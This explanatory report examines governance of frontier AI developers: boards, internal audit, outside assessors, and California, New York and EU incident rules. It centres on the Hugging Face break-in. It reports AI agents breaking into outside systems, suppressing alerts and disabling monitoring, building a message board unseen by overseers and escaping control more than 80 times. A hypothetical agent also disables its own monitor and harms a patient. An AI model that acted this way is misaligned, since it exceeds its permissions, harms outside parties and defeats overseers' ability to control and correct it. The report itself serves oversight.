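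Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The sale would not in itself remove the trust's right to elect directors, but it would bring in many investors seeking a return, who might come to see the trust as an obstacle. Anyone reading the offer documents should check how large that majority has to be and whose shares count towards it. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about OpenAI and calls for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a share sale there.

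### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body with the job of asking hard questions on behalf of the public. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee businesses such as advertising and self-driving cars. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its directors could not block a model for long if he wanted it released. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Directors at all three companies could still ask hard questions themselves.

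Alphabet and Meta have both tried outside bodies for other purposes. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, notes that Meta's Oversight Board reviews posts on Facebook and Instagram, and that Google closed an external advisory council on technology a week after announcing it. Alphabet and Meta have also long had teams of internal auditors, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to have when Schuett wrote.

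### What internal auditors would do

When a head of research briefs the board on a new model, a chief risk officer can give directors a second opinion on how large the risks are. In Schuett's account, the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust both reports, for example by pointing out a flawed method for measuring a risk. In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team.

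Gomez and colleagues divide auditors' possible work into three levels. An audit of a model checks whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters withstand attack. An audit of systems covers the safeguards and processes around the model, such as access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights and incident response. An audit of governance examines who has authority over decisions, including release approvals, escalation and overriding objections.

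| Level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast, as new attacks and models appear | High | High |
| Systems | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings from Gomez and colleagues are judgments rather than measurements, but they are a good reason to start at the bottom of the table. Developers already test their models and often pay outsiders to test them too, but far fewer people check whether developers follow their own procedures.

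Some of those checks need little knowledge of AI. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of all jobs using frontier models with a list of monitored jobs. An auditor who compared each model's approval date with the date the first outside user got it would have found the test in India.

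Auditors usually work from samples, so they are likely to find bad habits but miss a single disastrous mistake. If staff mishandled one alert in ten, an auditor who examines 30 closed alerts at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one mishandled alert. If they mishandled one in 100, the chance falls to 26%.

#### Whom they report to

The head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits for the board's approval and reports the findings directly to the board. Senior managers may see the findings and reply to them, but cannot interfere with the audits.

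At OpenAI, it is unclear which board the auditors should report to. The California agreement requires the Group to have an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, and auditors would usually report there. But the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, belongs to the Foundation. It might not see findings about a monitoring failure if they went only to the Audit and Risk Committee, so the auditors should send anything about safety to both.

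#### Employees or hired firms

A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or appoint its own head of audit who brings in specialists when necessary. Employees learn how the company works and keep its secrets inside, but may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. An outside firm is more detached, but must first learn how the company works.

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement, mainly because it lets a company show its most sensitive material to a few employees and the rest to hired specialists. It also seems the most realistic option, because few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and a developer could bring in an expert for one audit more easily than recruit a whole team.

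#### How often, and with what access

An annual audit is too slow on its own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company that audits its release process once a year could launch three models before anyone found a fault in the process. They suggest matching the interval to the subject. A yearly audit of the board's safety oversight might be enough, but monitoring changes quickly and would need quarterly or even continuous checks. Auditors should also be able to start a review at short notice after an incident.

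To check whether a developer follows its policies and organisation chart in practice, auditors also need internal reports, incident records, interviews with staff and, for some questions, logs and code. Each additional person with this access increases the risk that secrets will leak. A developer can reduce that risk by granting access in tiers, letting auditors read the most sensitive files only in a secure room, or having access expire when the audit ends.

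#### What they can't do

Auditors depend on the people they audit more than an organisation chart shows. They need engineers to tell them which records exist and what a log means, and managers to carry out their recommendations. A chief executive who can't edit an audit report may still be able to cut the budget for the next audit, unless the board sets it.

Schuett also lists friction, cost and the quality of the people as limits, and admits there isn't much empirical evidence for the benefits. Auditors may also lack the standing to challenge senior colleagues, which was a problem at British banks. They mostly check a company's existing safeguards, so they could have found that a monitor was switched off, but probably would not have predicted that AI agents would build a message board.

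### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Until recently, most outside assessors could examine a company only briefly. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days over three visits investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

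METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a broader method. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, then a public report that included confidential information only if the developer had agreed to release it. The method is useful to a board because it covers the whole company and METR can repeat it at intervals, whether or not a launch is due.

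In September, Altman promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of the programme. It also linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it will publish |
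|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after OpenAI has removed confidential details |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring still under discussion | Unclear | Findings, after similar removals |
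| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | General lessons, since it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

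Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers so, which is a decent protection because a refusal would make people curious.

#### Is this employee-like access?

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of the three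 safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

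OpenAI has a fair point about relevance. An assessor studying one training run doesn't need to read about salaries or product plans, and OpenAI is offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, which is more than most outsiders have ever had. But the critics are right about Slack and the list. An assessor who could search the company's messages might have learned about the agents' message board before the leaders of incident response did.

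A list of approved employees could leave out everyone who knows about a serious fault, even if OpenAI drew it up at random. If three of 100 employees know about the fault and assessors may talk to 20, the chance that the list includes at least one of the three is only 49%. Managers who choose the names will probably pick people who know the official project well, and may miss someone who is worried about something else.

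Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents but got a training run to analyse instead. Transluce's planned second visit comes closest to such a check, because it would include information on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, though he regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work.

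Anthropic's pledge of "employee-level access" deserves the same scrutiny, since any company can easily make that promise. It matters how long the assessors stay, whether they can approach any employee, who can remove passages from their reports, and whether they may look at past incidents and broken rules. At both companies, the board should also receive the assessors' full findings, including whatever the public version leaves out, because confidentiality justifies withholding details from competitors but not from directors.

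### What should be in the board's papers?

Directors can't read every test result, and they can miss bad news in a long report as easily as in a short one. They need a few figures that executives would rather not dwell on, taken from the same risk register that the evaluation, deployment and response teams use. A quarterly report at a hypothetical company might include these figures.

| Item | This quarter | What directors should ask |
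|---|---|---|
| Fixes due after incidents | 19, of which 4 are overdue, the oldest by 71 days | Which products depend on the overdue fixes? |
| Objections that executives overruled | 3 | Has any of them turned out to be right? |
| Drills in stopping a model | Two took under 30 minutes, and one at night took 52 | What was the person on call waiting for? |
| Jobs using AI agents that are under monitoring | 91% | What are the other 9% doing? |
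| Releases whose conditions changed | 2 | Did anyone repeat the tests? |
| Near misses | 12, up from 5 | Are there more faults, or are staff reporting more of them? |

Suppose the oldest overdue fix is for a filter that misses attacks split into small steps. One of the overruled objections came from an evaluator who wanted to retest the filter before the company raised customers' usage limits for the product. In the slow drill, the person on call couldn't find out who was allowed to withdraw that product.

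Read together, the entries show that the company expanded a product with a known weakness in its safeguards and no quick way to withdraw it. A director can see that without understanding how the filter works, and can ask the accountable executive to restore the old limit until the fix is done. If each team reported separately, none of this would look alarming, because the responders would report that they had finished 15 of 19 fixes on time, the evaluators that the model had passed its tests at launch, and the product staff that usage had grown.

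The chief risk officer should compile the report. The accountable executive should be able to add comments but not remove entries. Directors should be able to read any overruled objection in full, in the objector's own words. Staff will be tempted to make the figures look better by marking a fix as finished too early or calling an incident a near miss, so internal auditors should compare a sample of entries with the original records.

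The board's safety committee should hear the same day about any serious incident and any release that went ahead over the objection of the head of evaluation. It should also hear, without waiting for the end of the quarter, when a senior member of the safety staff resigns. A director should offer to talk to that person alone before they leave.

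## What does the law require of the structure?

A frontier developer could reject most advice about boards, auditors and reporting lines without breaking any law, but governments have begun to set some limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

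The two state laws mostly require a company to describe its own arrangements and then follow them. The EU's code of practice for complying with the AI Act goes further by setting out who should do what inside the company.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that staff do these things.

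Developers therefore have to cover evaluation, release and incident response in one document, which some voluntary frameworks did not do. But the legislature let each company decide what to write about them. A developer doesn't have to name an accountable executive, give its safety staff any independence, or say who can stop a release.

A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
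- A catastrophic risk comes true. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

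The company has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

These thresholds are high. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could probably qualify only as deception. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived the company and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, questions on which honest lawyers could easily disagree.

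The strongest part of the act protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious public danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If a case goes to court, the employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

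Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Directors therefore learn about some problems without relying on executives to tell them.

The list of protected recipients is short, though, and does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. His earlier warnings about monitoring might be protected if he gave them to someone with authority over him or over the problem.

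### New York

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses almost the same definitions as California but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

A large developer must also file a statement listing its owners and three contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The contacts answer officials' questions, but the law doesn't require any of them to be accountable for safety.

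The act does not protect staff who raise concerns, so they would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including rules on what companies must disclose after an incident. The department also supervises banks, so the office may take more interest than most regulators in who holds which job.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

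### Attempts to override the states

In November 2025 Congress was considering a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks. A coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the first version of New York's act, the National Law Review reports.

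An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York completed its act three months after the order was issued, and OpenAI was still publishing documents to comply with California's in May 2026. Congress could override both acts, and California's explicitly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Both states also provide for developers to report under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's.

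### The EU code's four roles

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to prescribing an organisational structure. It divides responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models, into four roles.

| Role | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or an independent council |
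| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking on the owners, and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

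This arrangement is the three lines model, overseen by a board. A company that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, can presume it has met this part of the code. A company may divide the roles differently, but it would then have to show that its version works. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director.

The code makes the people responsible for a risk also responsible for incident response. An executive who pushes for a launch would also have to manage the consequences if the model caused a serious incident. This is a good way to correct the incentives of a deployment team that would otherwise bear little of the loss.

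The third role is harder for some developers to fill. At OpenAI, Amelia Glaese, who leads the safety teams, and her boss, Mark Chen, also run research, so neither fits the code's description of the support role. OpenAI may have given the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but its public framework does not name anyone. Anthropic would have the same difficulty if it relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, because Jared Kaplan was also chief science officer when he took that post.

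Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these, a safety team may be unable to run its tests, even if it reports to the right people.

The code offers weaker protection than California's act to staff who raise concerns. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling able to speak up and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities. But these are only examples, and the code itself gives a dismissed employee no right to sue. The AI Office has opened a confidential Whistleblower Tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

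The code requires a company to explain to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why a model's risks are acceptable. Its most useful rule for joining the three functions is that the company must update the report if something seriously undermines that explanation, such as an incident, a near miss, new tools or a change in how people use the model. If the company undermines the explanation by altering the model, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. Under these rules, staff in O'Brien and colleagues' example of the raised prompt limit might have had to ask whether the old tests still applied.

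### Who has signed

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among more than 20 signatories of the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four roles. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

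| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, for companies that signed |
| Internal governance | Company describes its own | Company describes its own, in detail | Four roles |
| Named people | None | Three contacts for officials | Someone in each role, with no duty to publish names |
| Incident response | Company describes its own | Company describes its own, in detail | Risk owners manage it and the company investigates causes |
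| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who raise concerns | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel | Nothing specific | Non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

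For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. A $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of its revenue.

### One incident and eight dates

Suppose all three regimes apply to a company that sells an AI agent for maintaining hospital computers. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its security staff learn that the agent has broken into part of a French hospital's network that it had no permission to enter.

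At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the hospital tells the company's support team that the agent changed the settings on a drug pump and injured a patient. Responders find the agent doing the same thing at two hospitals in New York and take until the evening to cut off its access. The patient dies on 8 February. The company resolves the incident on 20 March.

| Report due | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
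| Wednesday 3 February | AI Office | Two days, but only if the break-in did serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as a public safety agency | 24 hours from finding an imminent danger, under both state laws |
| Saturday 6 February, 9 a.m. | New York's new office | 72 hours from learning of the injury |
| Saturday 6 February | AI Office | Five days from learning that the agent was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach |
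| Thursday 11 February | AI Office | Ten days for a death, on a cautious reading |
| Thursday 18 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from learning of the injury |
| Saturday 6 March | AI Office | Update four weeks after the first report, if the company filed that on 6 February |
| Wednesday 19 May | AI Office | Final report, 60 days after the company resolved the incident |

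The deadline for reporting the death is uncertain because, under the code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. That could be 1 February, when staff learned of the break-in, or 8 February, when the patient died. A careful company would count from 1 February.

No single team could have worked out these dates, because security staff knew about the break-in, support staff knew about the injury, and the lawyers knew the rules. Suppose a safety researcher had also noticed on Monday morning that the agent had disabled its own monitor. That might have been a critical safety incident in itself. If so, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on Thursday, two days before the date in the table. If the researcher's note had stayed in the safety team's files, the lawyers would have missed the earlier deadline because they didn't know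 about it.

Separate records can also produce inconsistent reports. The security team might tell the AI Office that the agent used a stolen password, while the safety team tells California that the company lost control of a model. Both could be true, but an investigator comparing them would wonder what else the company had left out. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

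The company therefore needs one log and one lawyer who files every report from it. Each log entry needs a time, a source and a note of how certain it is. The company can file before it understands everything, because under the EU code it can record what it doesn't yet know, and both states accept amended reports. The lawyer should read the log as it grows but have no say over whether responders shut the agent down.

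### OpenAI's companies

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit these laws. In its 28 May 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI divides responsibility for compliance between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for California's act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for the code. The Irish company's directors hold the oversight role for EU purposes. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is part of the OpenAI Foundation rather than either company.

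International businesses normally have a local company that answers to local regulators, but OpenAI's Irish directors oversee risks that mostly arise in American research. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, but it's hard to see how they could stop a training run in California. They also need to hear about problems quickly. OpenAI commits to presenting material changes to the framework to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, but does not mention telling either of them about an incident. Its unpublished incident plans may cover this.

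One accountable executive could coordinate the Irish and US companies if they had authority over every company in the group. Both boards should then get the same incident report at the same time. Otherwise, the Irish directors might tell the AI Office that a model is under control while the US committee is considering whether to withdraw it.

OpenAI's use of two frameworks also affects what California can enforce. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework for this purpose. The detailed rules on who approves a release are still in the older document. The newer one refers readers to them, so a court might treat those rules as part of it, but this is far from certain. Any company with two such documents has an incentive to make only vague promises in the enforceable one and put its firm promises in the other.

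The framework also became outdated quickly. OpenAI lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but that post became vacant about two months after publication.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit over the Hugging Face break-in with San Francisco Superior Court, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, plus 100 placeholders for parties the state might add. The state did not name either of the companies that OpenAI made responsible for the California act and the EU code.

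International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on general laws, so the state may not need to prove that the break-in met the frontier act's definition of a critical safety incident.

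Some of the facts seem undisputed. OpenAI itself has reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator-level control of some internal systems. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and in June OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

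Bonta said the break-in was one of 80 known incidents. According to the state, that figure comes from OpenAI, which disclosed more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still worrying, but the state knows about these incidents because OpenAI kept track of them.

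Bonta's claim that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety caused the attack will be harder to prove. His office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That argument looks stronger, because OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. But those warnings may have led to no action because the teams that saw them didn't understand their importance or know whom to tell. That could happen even at a company whose leaders cared a great deal about safety.

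The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The orders would probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific safeguards for testing, while the 2025 act leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

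OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that every major lab has the same problem. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other labs have reported similar behaviour, but that is only a partial defence, because the suit is also about what OpenAI told the public. International Business Times UK noted that no court had ruled on either claim.

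### More than paperwork?

The argument that these laws are paperwork is strongest for the two state laws. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared California's act with ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the regime foundational but limited. The principles come from a particular framework that the legislature never set out to follow, so the result is partly a difference of opinion about what the law is for. But the basic criticism is fair, because a company with three teams that never speak to one another could still write an accurate framework describing all three.

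The reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so a developer that is slow to notice or recognise one gets more time. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the agents' message board in May, but incident leaders still hadn't grasped its significance in early July. Lawyers could argue over which date counts as discovery. To be safe, a company should assume that anything an employee knows counts as known to the company, which gives it a reason to build an escalation path that works.

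An incident can also become public before any legal reporting deadline passes. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced the link the next day. Even if the code covered the research models involved, its five-day reporting deadline would not have expired until 25 July, and the AI Office couldn't fine anyone until August.

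Lawsuits may also make staff more careful about what they write down, because an evaluator's blunt note in a risk register is as useful to a prosecutor as it is to responders. If lawyers respond by moving sensitive discussions out of the register, the threat of legal action will have separated the teams further. Regulators could reduce this risk by counting a candid record in the company's favour and treating a missing one as a reason to investigate further.

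The EU code has the best chance of changing how a company works, because it assigns roles and requires companies to reconsider a model's risks after incidents. There is little evidence yet that it has changed how companies work. SaferAI scored companies' governance in December 2025, before enforcement began, so repeating the scoring could help show whether governance has changed since.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

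The AI Office would learn more by asking about one incident than by requesting documents, because a developer can answer a document request by collecting a file from each department. The Office could ask who held each of the four roles on the day of the incident, when each of them heard about it, and what they did next.
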